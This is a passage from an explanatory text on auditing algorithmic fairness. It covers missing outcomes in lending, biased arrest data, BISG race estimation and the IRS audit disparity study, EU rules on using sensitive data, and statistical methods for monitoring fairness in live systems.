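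The same method fails in group B, where the officers approve only 420 and 480 people. The people they approve repay at rates of 78.6% and 72.5%, and extending the line through these points gives an estimated base rate of 20%, half the true figure. Extrapolation is least reliable for the group that officers refuse most often.

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, used differences between bail judges in New York City, where judges are assigned to cases almost at random. They found that an algorithm recommended release for white defendants 8 percentage points more often than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct, although it did not use race. This difference accounted for 77% of the overall racial gap in its recommendations. In *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (2025), they used the same judges to build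 algorithms that removed this difference and predicted more accurately. The method only works when decision-makers differ, so a lender that lets one model decide every case by one threshold cannot use it.

An auditor who has no experiment and no variation among decision-makers to draw on can state an assumption and report the range of results it allows. For example, if refused applicants would repay at most half as often as approved ones, the true positive rate is at least 75% in group A and at least 57% in group B. This method places no burden on applicants, but the lender still can't tell from it whether the rates are equal.

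*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) examines 372,346 loan applications to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. Only about a third led to loans, so whether the other applicants would have defaulted is unknown. Among applicants who got loans, a credit score's mean squared error was 24% larger for those with below-median incomes than for the rest. For this gap to disappear across all applications, applicants who got no loan would have to be at least 1.69 times as likely to default as borrowers with the same recorded details. Someone who knows the bank's customers can judge whether that is plausible. The conclusion also depends on the measure, since the score ranked defaulters above other borrowers about equally well in both income groups.

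Sometimes an auditor can act without knowing the missing outcomes. Liu and colleagues show how to test whether any possible set of missing outcomes would make a model one of the best available. If none would, they construct an alternative that is more accurate for both groups, whatever the missing outcomes are, and does not widen the gap in selection rates.

### Arrests, searches and feedback

In criminal justice, the recorded outcome depends on where police look. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) defines the false positives and calibration of COMPAS in terms of rearrests, not crimes. Suppose two districts each have 1,000 defendants, of whom 200 reoffend. Police rearrest 60% of the reoffenders in the first district and 30% in the second. A perfect model flags all 400 reoffenders and nobody else.

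This model appears to make mistakes when it is checked against the arrest records. In the first district, it flagged 80 of the 880 people without a new arrest, a false positive rate of 9%. In the second, it flagged 140 of 940, or 15%. The model looks biased against the second district only because police there miss more crime. The measured precision is also wrong, at 60% in the first district and 30% in the second. But the true positive rate is correctly 100% in both, because the model flagged everyone whom police arrested. For an imperfect model, this rate is also accurate if the reoffenders police catch are typical of all reoffenders in their district, but not if police watch flagged people more closely.

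A model trained on these arrests would have the opposite bias. It would rate people in the first district as twice as risky, and a calibration check against arrests would support those ratings. COMPAS could have the same problem. If police missed more white reoffenders than Black ones, its ratings would be too harsh on Black defendants despite the similar rearrest rates that Northpointe cited.

More policing can also make a model look fairer. If police arrest more low-risk people from a group and the court releases them, the group's false positive rate falls even though the court wrongly detains as many people as before (Corbett-Davies and Goel).

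The direction of the bias can depend on how an analyst treats missing cases. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) considers a model of who is carrying contraband, which police discover only when they search someone. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each include 100 carriers. Police search 100 people in group A and find 40 carriers, and search 300 people in group B on weaker suspicion and find 70. A model that learns only from searches will assign group A a higher risk, because 40% of searches in that group found contraband, compared with 23% in group B. If the analyst instead counts unsearched people as innocent, group B looks riskier, at 7% against 4%.

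When a model's predictions guide later searches, its errors can persist. Suppose a police force sends 60 patrols to one district and 40 to another, although crime is equally common in both. If each patrol finds the same amount of crime, 60% of the recorded crime will come from the first district. A model that assigns next year's patrols in proportion to recorded crime will produce the same split, and the new records will seem to confirm its forecast. Amsterdam's Smart Check carried a similar risk because it learned from past investigations.

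A lender can get stuck in the same way. If people in group B who score 0.1 became much better borrowers, the lender would never find out, because it refuses them all.

### When the record is an employer's decision

Hiring models often learn from employers' past choices, which may be discriminatory. In *The Illusion of Fairness*, Sariola, Button and colleagues tested how this affects fairness measures. They used an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 40,208 fictitious applications to 13,371 US job openings, with comparable CVs for applicants of different ages. Employers called back 19% of applicants aged about 30 and 14% of those aged about 50 or 65.

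Sariola and colleagues trained models to imitate these decisions after applying a common fix: they deleted older applicants without callbacks from the training data until both age groups had the same callback rate. Each model then recommended the top 16% of applicants. When judged against employers' actual decisions, a random forest model had a false positive rate 3.1 percentage points higher for older applicants than for younger ones, so it seemed to favour older applicants slightly.

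The researchers then corrected the test data by changing some younger applicants' callbacks to rejections and some older applicants' rejections to callbacks until the two groups' callback rates matched. Measured against the corrected data, the same random forest's false positive rate was 4.2 points higher for younger applicants. The gap for a neural network was 9.5 points, which is the source of the paper's headline figure of about 10%. Correcting the training data as well reduced the random forest's gap to 1.7 points.

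The exact figures depend on which decisions the researchers changed. They used a model to predict each applicant's chances at both ages, and meant to change the decisions where age had mattered most. But for older applicants, the printed procedure selects those for whom age seems to have mattered least, which may be a misprint. The researchers also acknowledge that they don't know the applicants' true quality. Still, the change of direction is a serious warning about tests that treat past decisions as correct. Because the CVs were comparable by design, comparing selection rates alone would have been a fair test here, without correcting any records.

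### Which measures still work

| | Record measures the wrong thing | Outcomes missing for people refused | Unequal scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rates | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Predictive parity | Holds only for the stand-in | Works | Misleading |
| True positive rate | Holds only for the stand-in | Gives only a range | Works if the cases found are typical of their group |
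| False positive rate | Holds only for the stand-in | Gives only a range | Misleading |
| Calibration | Holds only for the stand-in | Works only above the threshold | Misleading |

None of the three failures affects selection rates, but those rates did not reveal the bias in the health algorithm. An auditor who suspects that a model predicts the wrong target needs a second, independent measure of what the organisation cares about, such as the health records that Obermeyer and colleagues used.

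Delayed outcomes cause a further problem in live systems, even when the records are otherwise sound. Rambachan and colleagues counted only defaults within five months, which occurred on 2.0% of the loans. Comparisons between groups are misleading if one group's loans are newer. Suppose half of all defaults happen in the first year. The lender's loans to group A are old enough for all 120 defaults to have appeared, while those to group B are a year old and show only 40. The lender would see 80% of group A and 90% of group B in good standing, and might conclude that it was holding group B to a stricter standard. Counting only first-year defaults would give a default rate of 10% in both groups, but would miss any difference that appears later.

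By the time the full outcomes arrive, the lender may also have replaced the model. Before those outcomes arrive, selection rates can serve as an early warning. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) proposes a monitor that adds up how far the gap in selection rates exceeds a limit in each period and raises an alert when the total gets too large. Narla tested it only on a simulated change. The monitor would not raise an alert if the lender kept approving 40% of group B while the share who would repay rose from 40% to 60%.

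## When group membership is not recorded

A lender can calculate selection rates without outcome data, but it must know which group each applicant belongs to, and many organisations lack this information. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) explains that US credit card and car loan companies must show they don't discriminate by race, yet may only ask applicants to state their race voluntarily, and the answer must not affect the decision. Mortgage lenders do record race, because a separate law requires them to report it. In the EU, data protection law restricts the collection of data on race, religion, political opinions and trade union membership, as *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) notes.

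Many people also prefer not to answer demographic questions. Wang and colleagues note that people applying for jobs in fields dominated by the opposite sex may leave them blank because they fear discrimination. Unanswered questions limited DWP's check and contributed to the missing race data at pymetrics.

### Asking people and matching records

The most direct remedy is to ask people which group they belong to, but those who answer may differ from those who don't. Suppose the lender in the loan example surveys applicants after deciding on their loans. Everyone in group A replies. In group B, half of the 400 approved applicants reply, but only a quarter of the 600 refused applicants do. The lender sees 200 approvals among 350 people in group B, or 57%, and calculates an impact ratio of 0.95 instead of 0.67. Asking before the decision avoids this problem, although people who expect a refusal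 may still be less willing to answer.

An organisation can also match its log to another record that includes race. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) did this in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, using voter registrations from North Carolina, which required voters to state their race until 1993. Matching by name and address gave a unique match rate of 47% and about 2.5 million records. This method misses people who don't vote or have recently moved, so the researchers reweighted the sample to resemble the US population. They used the matched sample mainly to check estimates that covered everyone.

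### Estimating race from a surname and an address

Those estimates came from a version of Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), the usual method in the US. It starts with the share of people with a given surname who belong to each group, which the census publishes, and adjusts it for where the person lives. For surname s and neighbourhood g, the probability that someone belongs to group B is:

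P(B | s, g) = P(B | s) × P(g | B) / [P(B | s) × P(g | B) + P(A | s) × P(g | A)]

Here P(g | B) is the share of all group B people who live in the neighbourhood. Suppose half of the people with an applicant's surname belong to group B, and the applicant's neighbourhood is home to 0.3% of all group B people but only 0.1% of all group A people. The probability is then:

(0.5 × 0.003) / (0.5 × 0.003 + 0.5 × 0.001) = 75%

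The surname gives even odds, and the neighbourhood multiplies them by three.

The formula assumes that, within each group, people's surnames have nothing to do with where they live, which is often untrue. If group B families with this surname mostly settled elsewhere, the same share of each group's members with that surname might live in the neighbourhood, and the true probability would be 50%. The census figures also describe residents rather than loan applicants, so if group B residents apply less often than their neighbours, the formula will overestimate how many applicants belong to group B.

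### How estimates distort a gap

Even perfectly accurate probabilities can give the wrong gap. Suppose the lender's 2,000 applicants live in two neighbourhoods of 1,000 people each. Group B makes up 75% of one and 25% of the other. In both, the lender approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B, so the true impact ratio is 0.67. An analyst who doesn't know applicants' groups sees only that the lender approved 450 people in the first neighbourhood and 550 in the second.

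The analyst could count each person as partly A and partly B, in proportion to the probabilities. Each person in the first neighbourhood then counts as 0.75 of a group B applicant, and each person in the second as 0.25. The estimated approval rates are:

Group B: (0.75 × 450 + 0.25 × 550) / 1,000 = 47.5%

Group A: (0.25 × 450 + 0.75 × 550) / 1,000 = 52.5%

The impact ratio appears to be 0.90, so the lender passes the four-fifths rule. Weighting removes most of the measured gap because it divides each neighbourhood's approvals as if the lender had approved both groups at the same rate there.

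Chen and colleagues derived the size of this error. For each group, the true rate minus the weighted estimate equals the average covariance between membership and approval among people with the same proxy values, divided by the group's share of the population. In this example, the covariance for group A in each neighbourhood is 0.75 × 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.0375. Dividing by group A's share, 0.5, gives 0.075, so the estimate is 7.5 percentage points below the true rate of 60%.

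Another approach, thresholding, assigns a person to a group if their probability of belonging to it is above some cut-off. With a cut-off of 50%, everyone in the first neighbourhood counts as B and everyone in the second as A, which gives approval rates of 45% for B and 55% for A. The gap is again too small, but thresholding can also exaggerate it. Suppose the lender treats neighbours alike, approving 30% of each group in the first neighbourhood and 70% of each group in the second. The true rates are still 60% for A and 40% for B, because most of A live in the second neighbourhood and most of B in the first. Thresholding now gives 70% for A and 30% for B, while weighting gives the correct rates.

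Elzayn and colleagues also use a linear estimate, which fits a straight line to the approval rate against the probability of belonging to group B. The line's values at 0% and 100% are the estimated approval rates for A and B. In the original example, approval falls from 55% to 45% as the probability rises from 25% to 75%, so the line gives the correct rates of 60% for A and 40% for B. If the lender treats neighbours alike, the line gives 90% for A and 10% for B.

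| Where the gap arises | True gap | Weighted | Thresholded | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within neighbourhoods | 20 points | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Between neighbourhoods | 20 points | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| Half of each | 20 points | 12.5 | 25 | 50 |

Two wrong estimates can be more useful than one if the true gap lies between them, as in the last row. Elzayn and colleagues proved that this holds for the weighted and linear estimates if two patterns run in the same direction. Among people with the same estimated probability of being in group B, those who really are in B must fare worse. Among people who are really in the same group, those with a higher estimated probability of being in B must also fare worse. The range in the last row is wide, but even the weighted estimate gives an impact ratio of 0.78, so the analyst can tell that the lender fails the four-fifths rule.

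The range can exclude the true gap if the patterns conflict. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a lender favours disadvantaged applicants over their neighbours, but most disadvantaged applicants live in a poor area where the lender approves few people. The true gap is 10 points, but weighting gives 18, thresholding gives 46, and the linear estimate is even larger.

Chen and colleagues examined about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 for which they knew the applicants' race. They set that information aside and estimated race from the local census area alone. Thresholding overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black and Hispanic applicants, while weighting understated them. A stricter cut-off made the overstatement worse, and a 90% cut-off left 63% of applicants unclassified. The error was smaller at 50% partly because two opposite errors happened to offset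 each other.

These errors have legal consequences. The US consumer finance regulator used BISG in a case that ended in a $98 million fine for a large car lender, and the method became controversial partly because some studies found that it overstated disparities. Analysts who report a gap based on BISG should say how they converted the probabilities into group totals, because that choice can change the conclusion.

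When a model makes the decisions, the analyst can make the weighted estimate exact by estimating race from all of the model's inputs as well as the address. The model's output depends only on its inputs, so everyone with the same values gets the same decision and the covariance is zero. This method requires a separate dataset that contains both the inputs and people's race, which is difficult to find.

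McCartan, Fisher and Goldin (2023) agree that BISG errors generally shrink the measured gap. Their paper, *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, proposes a different correction, which uses differences between surnames to recover the true gap. Suppose that in one neighbourhood, people with one surname are 80% B and the lender approves 44% of them, while people with another are 30% B and it approves 54%. Only approval rates of 60% for A and 40% for B fit both figures. The method works if surname affects approval only through race, once the analyst accounts for address and other recorded facts, so it fails if surname is also linked to class or family wealth that the log doesn't record.

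### Racial disparities in US tax audits

Elzayn and colleagues applied the weighted and linear estimates to tax audits by the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which does not record taxpayers' race. They used about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and 780,000 audits of them. To estimate the probability that each taxpayer was Black, they combined surnames and neighbourhoods with first names, which distinguish Black Americans better than surnames do.

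The weighted estimate of the IRS audit rate was 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for others, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. The linear estimate of the gap was 1.34 points. The two estimates imply that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at between 2.9 and 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers.

That range depends on two conditions, so the researchers tested both on the matched North Carolina voters. The IRS audited Black taxpayers more often than others with the same estimated probability of being Black. Within each race, audits also became more common as that probability rose. Voter records from six other states and estimates based on addresses alone gave similar results. The conditions matter because earlier bounds that don't assume them couldn't establish which group the IRS audited more often.

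Most of the gap came from people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to workers on low and middle incomes. The IRS audits claimants more than other taxpayers, and Black taxpayers claim the credit more often, but that explains only part of the gap. Among claimants, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of others. Among people who didn't claim the credit, the gap was 0.10 to 0.18 percentage points. The upper figure is less certain, because the true gap among non-claimants in North Carolina was slightly larger than the linear estimate.

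The IRS largely automates its selection of claimants for audit, using rules and risk scores that do not include race. To find out what caused the gap, the researchers needed to know how much tax people had underpaid, including people the IRS hadn't chosen to audit. They used nearly 72,000 audits of randomly selected taxpayers. Black claimants were audited more often than other claimants who had underpaid by similar amounts.

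The researchers then trained their own models on the random audits. Models that predicted wrongly claimed credits selected Black claimants more often than others, while models that predicted the largest total underpayments selected them less often. The people who underpaid most had hidden business income and were disproportionately not Black. Returns from Black claimants more often appeared to break the rules on which children a taxpayer can claim. As with the health algorithm that predicted cost, much of the disparity depended on what the organisation chose to predict. Predicting total underpayment would make each audit more expensive, since business income is harder to check, but the audits would find more unpaid tax.

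In a letter to Congress that September, Werfel (2023), then IRS commissioner, wrote that internal work had confirmed the study's general findings. The agency promised substantially fewer postal audits focused on the EITC and similar credits. It had also changed how its risk scores used information about where children live, and it was testing two other ways of selecting cases. In an earlier letter, Werfel had stressed that the estimated race probabilities were used only to analyse past audits and would never be used to choose whom to audit.

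A year later, the Treasury Advisory Committee on Racial Equity's *Report from the Audit Disparities and Fairness in Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024) identified another cause. The IRS uses birth records to check whether a claimant is related to a child, and these records were more often incomplete for Black taxpayers, especially unmarried parents. The subcommittee could not tell whether the IRS's new scoring system would reduce the gap, and recommended that the IRS start collecting data on race.

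The IRS had also partly blamed dishonest tax preparers, whom it said Black claimants were more likely to use. The subcommittee could not verify this, and judging by the agency's figures, preparers probably explain little of the disparity. Black taxpayers made up an estimated 26% of EITC claimants who used high-risk preparers and 20% of all claimants. Even if the IRS audited only those preparers' customers, at a uniform rate, Black claimants would be audited about 1.4 times as often as others, far below the ratio of between 2.9 and 4.4.

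It is still unclear whether the racial gap has narrowed. Hood (2026) reports in *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest* that middle-income taxpayers remain the least likely to face an audit. That suggests the burden on poorer taxpayers persists, but it does not measure the difference by race.

### What EU law allows

European organisations have recently gained more freedom to collect the data that the IRS lacks. The EU's AI Act originally let only companies that develop high-risk systems use sensitive data to look for bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has been in force since 27 July 2026, and its new Article 4a extends the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to developers and users of other AI systems and models. The rules cover "special categories" of data, which include ethnicity, religion and health but not sex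 or age.

Use of the data must be strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The European Commission had proposed requiring only that it be necessary, but the Council and Parliament made the test stricter, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). For the newly included organisations, the suspected bias must also be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination.

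Every organisation must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must limit reuse, control access, keep the data from other parties and record why it needed the data. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.

Some of these safeguards make it harder to check a live model. A lender that deletes applicants' ethnicity after correcting a gap can't use the same records to check again a year later, when more repayment outcomes are known. The ban on access by other parties also seems to prevent a lender from giving the data to an outside auditor. It is also unclear whether an organisation that could estimate ethnicity from surnames can claim that it strictly needs the real data. The estimates may themselves count as sensitive data, so using them might not avoid the restrictions.

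Article 4a permits checks for bias but does not require the newly included organisations to make them. Providers of high-risk systems must look for bias in their data from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. They can already use the permission to prepare for this duty.

### The privacy objection

The EU's data protection authorities warned in January 2026 that the changes must not weaken people's rights, Mondaq reports. Campaigners went further and opposed the law. In *The AI Omnibus* (2026), the network European Digital Rights (EDRi) and eight other groups object that Article 4a could make sensitive data a normal part of AI development instead of an exception. They also doubt that pseudonymisation, a safeguard that replaces names with codes, will protect people, because advanced AI tools can often identify someone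 from the remaining details. They argue that regulators will struggle to notice misuse in systems that are not high-risk, because most of the AI Act's requirements do not apply to those systems.

The last point is the strongest. An organisation has to write down its reasons for using the data, but that protects people only if a regulator reads them. But leaving race out of the record did not protect Black taxpayers from extra audits, and it made the disparity harder to find. Estimating race from names also creates sensitive data, without people's knowledge and with more errors than asking them. A lender could reduce the risk by asking only a random sample of applicants and storing their answers separately from the rest of the log.

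### Measuring groups without identifying people

An analyst needs only the totals for each group and does not have to know who belongs to it. One way to get these totals is to limit who handles the individual records. In the tax study, Treasury staff matched the voter records in an isolated system and gave the other researchers only anonymised results.

Encryption methods can allow bias checks in which nobody holds the complete data. Chen and colleagues wrote in 2018 that secure protocols for such checks were lacking, but the basic arithmetic, called secret sharing, is simple. Suppose each applicant in the loan example writes down 1 for group B or 0 for group A, then splits that number into two random-looking parts. Someone in group B might send 734 to a regulator and −733 to a charity. Neither number alone reveals the applicant's group, but they add up to 1.

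The lender then tells the regulator and the charity which applicants it approved. Each adds up its own numbers for those applicants and publishes only the total. The two totals add up to 400, the number of approved applicants in group B. Repeating this for all 2,000 applicants shows that 1,000 are in group B. These counts are enough to calculate both approval rates and the impact ratio of 0.67. The method fails if the regulator and the charity secretly combine their data, and it cannot help with applicants who refuse to answer or who lie. It is also unclear whether sharing numbers like these would breach Article 4a's ban on transferring sensitive data.

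Where nobody has stated their group, an analyst can still estimate totals without deciding who belongs where. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) proposes this approach, called quantification. In a simple version, suppose a classifier labels 80% of group B people as B, but also 10% of group A people. It labels 380 of the lender's 1,000 approved applicants as B. If x of them really belong to group B, then:

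0.8x + 0.1(1,000 − x) = 380

This gives x = 400, the correct number. The same calculation for refused applicants gives 600. Counting the classifier's labels directly would have produced an impact ratio of 0.75. The correction depends on the classifier having the same error rates among approved and refused applicants, which is doubtful if, for example, it recognises group B people more easily in poor neighbourhoods. This method also offers less privacy than secret sharing, because a lender that has the classifier could use it to label individuals.

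Published totals can reveal someone's group. If the lender reports the number of approved applicants from group B before and after approving one more person, the difference shows whether that person belongs to group B. Differential privacy protects against this by adding a small random error to each total. If the lender has approved 400 of 1,000 applicants, an error of five people changes the approval rate by at most half a percentage point. If it has approved 8 of 20, the same error could make the rate appear as low as 15% or as high as 65%.

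## Telling a real gap from chance in a live system

The counts in a live log vary by chance even when nobody adds random errors to them. A lender that treats two groups alike may still approve a slightly higher share of applicants from one group this week and from the other next week. With a year of data, an analyst can usually tell a real gap from this variation with a single significance test. An operator that wants early warning has to use much smaller samples and reassess the gap as new cases arrive.

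### A monitoring set-up

A monitor takes the latest part of the prediction log, called a window, and calculates a fairness measure for every group with enough people in it. It then calculates an interval, a range that probably contains the true value, and alerts someone if the interval falls outside limits the operator has set. That person has to decide whether the gap is real and what to do about it.

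*Bias drift for models in production*, from Amazon's cloud computing business AWS, gives an example in which software checks a new two-day window of data every two days, and the operator wants the bias measure to stay between −0.1 and 0.1. The software computes a confidence interval for the measure by bootstrapping, or drawing many random samples from the window's data, with replacement, to see how much the measure varies between them. It raises an alert only if the whole interval lies outside the allowed range. According to AWS's *CloudWatch Metrics for Bias Drift Analysis*, the service closed to new customers on 30 July 2026, but existing customers can still use it. Databricks' *Monitor fairness and bias for classification models* describes a simpler option, in which the model's owner sets a threshold for the measure and has alerts sent to an on-call person or team.

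Suppose the lender in the loan example gets 30 applicants from each group in two days and approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B. The gap is 20 percentage points, but its 95% interval runs from about −5 to 45 points. The interval overlaps the allowed range, so there is no alert. According to AWS's documentation, an overlap means the true value is likely to be within the allowed range. That interpretation is too generous, because these 60 decisions fit a true gap of 40 points about as well as they fit no gap.

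If the lender's true approval rates stayed at 60% and 40%, about 12% of such windows would produce an alert, or roughly 20 a year. If it approved half of each group, chance would still produce about one alert a year. An analyst can tell these two lenders apart by counting alerts over a year, but not from a single alert.

A monitor that flags gaps without using a confidence interval would raise many more false alarms. If each monitoring window has 30 applicants per group and both groups have a true approval rate of 50%, the size of the observed gap averages about 10 percentage points. It exceeds 10 points in more than a third of windows.

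The operator also has to choose what to measure. In *FairCanary*, Ghosh, Shanbhag and Wilson (2022) object that developers choose the limits for most fairness measures ad hoc, and that the results depend on the score threshold. Their method instead ranks each group's members by score, divides each group into equal bins, and compares the average scores bin by bin. With five bins of 200 people, the gaps in the loan example's scores are 0, 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 from top to bottom, so the groups differ most in the middle. The method can reveal a change in scores before it affects any decisions, and it needs no outcome data. But it ignores differences in base rates, as demographic parity does, and the developer still has to choose a limit for the alert.

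A fault in the data may cause an alert. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) examined a model that predicts hospital readmission. The researchers trained it at an academic hospital and applied it to a safety-net hospital, where it was less accurate for some patients. They found that one input had been extracted incorrectly from the safety-net hospital's records. After they corrected it, differences in patients' recorded characteristics no longer caused a significant drop in accuracy for any subgroup.

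Few hospitals seem to plan for this kind of review. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* recommends that hospitals set a minimum performance standard for each group in advance, repeat the check at fixed intervals and make one person responsible for it. Only one of the studies it reviewed reported subgroup results in the way it recommends, and none had set a minimum in advance.

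### What small samples can detect

With 30 applicants per group, approval rates of 60% and 40% give a z of about 1.5. That is below the 1.96 threshold, so the gap isn't statistically significant, but this isn't evidence that the lender is fair. If the true rates are 60% and 40%, samples of this size produce a significant result only about a third of the time. To detect the gap 80% of the time, the analyst needs about 97 applicants per group. Detecting a gap half as large requires about 390 per group.

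Measures that use outcomes often need even larger samples, because they compare only part of each group. Equal opportunity, for example, compares only people who would repay a loan. The usable sample is smallest when the outcome is rare. In a study of operations on US veterans, women had about 3,700 operations a quarter, and fewer than 1% of these patients died within 30 days. Any test of how well a model identified women who would die therefore relied on fewer than 40 deaths a quarter.

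Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, tested an audit on invented patients with 16 diseases and 15 ways of dividing them into groups. The size of a gap correlated only moderately with how often it was statistically significant (a rank correlation of 0.56, where 1 is a perfect match). The correlation rose to 0.78 when they divided each gap by the smallest gap the sample could reliably detect. An auditor who reports only significant gaps is therefore partly reporting which groups are large. Publishing the smallest detectable gap next to each result would help readers tell a fair result from an uninformative one.

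Very small groups can also create large gaps. Narla tested models on COMPAS data that included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. For one model, the largest difference in error rates between any two groups was 1.000, the highest possible value. Leaving out groups with fewer than 30 people reduced it to 0.296. A method for equalising selection rates had seemed to widen the gap for two of the three COMPAS models, but it narrowed the gap for all three when those groups were left out.

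A minimum group size prevents such results, but it leaves small groups unchecked. The operator can use a longer window for those groups. If a lender gets five applicants a month from a group, it will take six months to reach a minimum of 30, and a new problem could go unnoticed for most of that time.

### False alarms from repeated checks

If there is no real gap and a lender runs twelve independent monthly tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Testing several groups and several measures each month raises that chance further.

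The Benjamini–Hochberg correction deals with many tests at once. It uses each test's p-value, which is the chance of seeing a gap at least that large if there were no real difference. The analyst ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a limit equal to its rank, divided by the number of tests, times 5%. Suppose the lender makes ten comparisons in one month, and five of them have p-values below 5%:

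| Rank | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| 4 | 3.1% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 4.2% | 2.5% |

The analyst finds the last row whose p-value is within its limit, here the third, and reports that result and all those above it. Without the correction, the analyst would have reported all five. The correction limits the expected share of false findings among those reported to 5%, as long as the tests are independent or their errors tend to go in the same direction. A stricter method, which compares every p-value with 5% divided by ten, would have kept only the first.

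This works for a fixed number of tests, but a live monitor keeps testing indefinitely. The lender could halve the permitted chance of a false alarm at each check, to 2.5%, 1.25% and so on, which would keep the total chance below 5% however long the monitoring ran. But by the twelfth month it would need a z-score of about 4.4 to report a gap.

### Testing by betting

*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) proposes a test that an analyst can check as often as they like. The test treats the audit as a series of bets against the claim that the groups have equal rates.

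The analyst starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and takes applicants in pairs, one from each group. Before seeing the decisions on a pair, the analyst chooses a stake, λ, between −1 and 1. An approval counts as 1 and a refusal as 0, and each pair multiplies the wealth by:

1 + λ × (output for A − output for B)

With λ = 0.5, the wealth grows by half when the lender approves only the applicant from group A, halves when the lender approves only the applicant from group B, and stays the same when both get the same decision. If the lender approves only A in the first pair, both in the second and only B in the third, the wealth goes from 1 to 1.5, stays there, and then falls to 0.75. The test rejects fairness, meaning equal approval rates, when the wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable chance of a false alarm. For a 5% chance, that threshold is 20.

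In the loan example, the lender approves only A in 36% of pairs (0.6 × 0.6) and only B in 16% (0.4 × 0.4). Because the wealth multiplies, its growth is easiest to follow in logarithms. The average growth per pair is:

0.36 × ln 1.5 + 0.16 × ln 0.5 = 0.035

The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.0, so the test needs roughly 85 pairs on average, though a single run can be much shorter or longer.

The analyst can look at any time because, when the lender is fair, gains and losses balance, so the expected wealth after each pair equals the wealth before it. Suppose the wealth had a 10% chance of ever reaching 20. An analyst who planned to stop there would average at least 0.1 × 20 = 2 after starting with 1, which is impossible if the expected wealth never grows. By the same reasoning, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%, however long the analyst watches. This result is called Ville's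 inequality. The z-test lacks this protection because its 5% applies to a single look.

In the loan example, a stake of −0.5 would shrink the wealth because it bets on the wrong group. A stake of 0.9 bets on the right group but would also shrink the wealth, because it loses 90% of it whenever the lender approves only B. The analyst doesn't know the rates in advance, so Chugg and colleagues start with a stake of zero and adjust it after each pair, keeping it between −0.5 and 0.5.

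Adjusting the stake also helps when a gap appears late. Suppose the lender approves half of each group for the first 100 pairs, then the rates change to 60% and 40%. With a fixed stake of 0.5, the wealth would typically fall below 0.001 during the fair period, and the test would then need about 290 pairs to detect the gap instead of 85. A stake that stays close to zero until the gap appears avoids most of this loss.

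The same test works for equal opportunity if the analyst forms pairs from people who would repay. To allow for a tolerance, the analyst subtracts it from the difference in each pair and splits the starting wealth between two bets, one on each group. Each bet then has to grow 40-fold instead of 20-fold. With a tolerance of 10 points, it would take about 360 pairs to show that the lender's 20-point gap is too large.

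Chugg and colleagues compared the betting test with repeated ordinary tests on credit, census and insurance data. Repeating an ordinary test without a correction sometimes found a gap sooner, but only in settings where its false alarm rate was above 50%. The betting test kept its false alarm rate within the set limit, and it was almost always the fastest at any given false alarm rate.

### Cumulative-sum charts

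Narla proposed monitoring selection rates with a cumulative-sum chart, which keeps a running total of how far a measure exceeds a tolerance. Factories use these charts to monitor production, and *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts* (Maghsoodloo, 2013) describes them mainly as a way to detect gradual shifts. Narla's version has a tolerance of 10 points plus one point of slack, and raises an alert when the total passes 10 points.

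Suppose the lender's gap is 10, 12, 14, 15 and 16 points in successive months. The running total of the excess over 11 points is then 0, 1, 4, 8 and 13, so the alert comes in the fifth month. A monitor that judged each month separately might have missed the trend, because no single month's gap stands out. A constant gap of 20 points would raise an alert in the second month.

In the standard version, the total never falls below zero, so a long fair period doesn't delay the response to a new gap. But unlike the betting test, the chart doesn't limit the overall probability of a false alarm. If it runs long enough, chance will eventually set it off, so analysts describe a chart by how long it runs, on average, before its first false alarm.

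With small samples, a false alarm can come very soon. Suppose the lender approves half of each group and has 30 applicants from each group a month. In about 9% of months, chance alone produces a gap large enough to trigger Narla's alert immediately. The chance of a false alarm within a year is therefore more than two in three, even before counting alerts from smaller gaps that add up.

Operators can raise the alert level to suit their data, but the right level is hard to find. Roy and colleagues simulated charts for many diseases and found that missed shifts and false alarms depended much more on which patients the simulation had randomly drawn than on the disease. A level that worked for one set of patients did not reliably work for another.

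### Drift in simulated and real data

Drift is a change over time in the people a model makes predictions about, in the outcomes, or in the model itself. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* defines fairness drift as performance that changes differently across groups.

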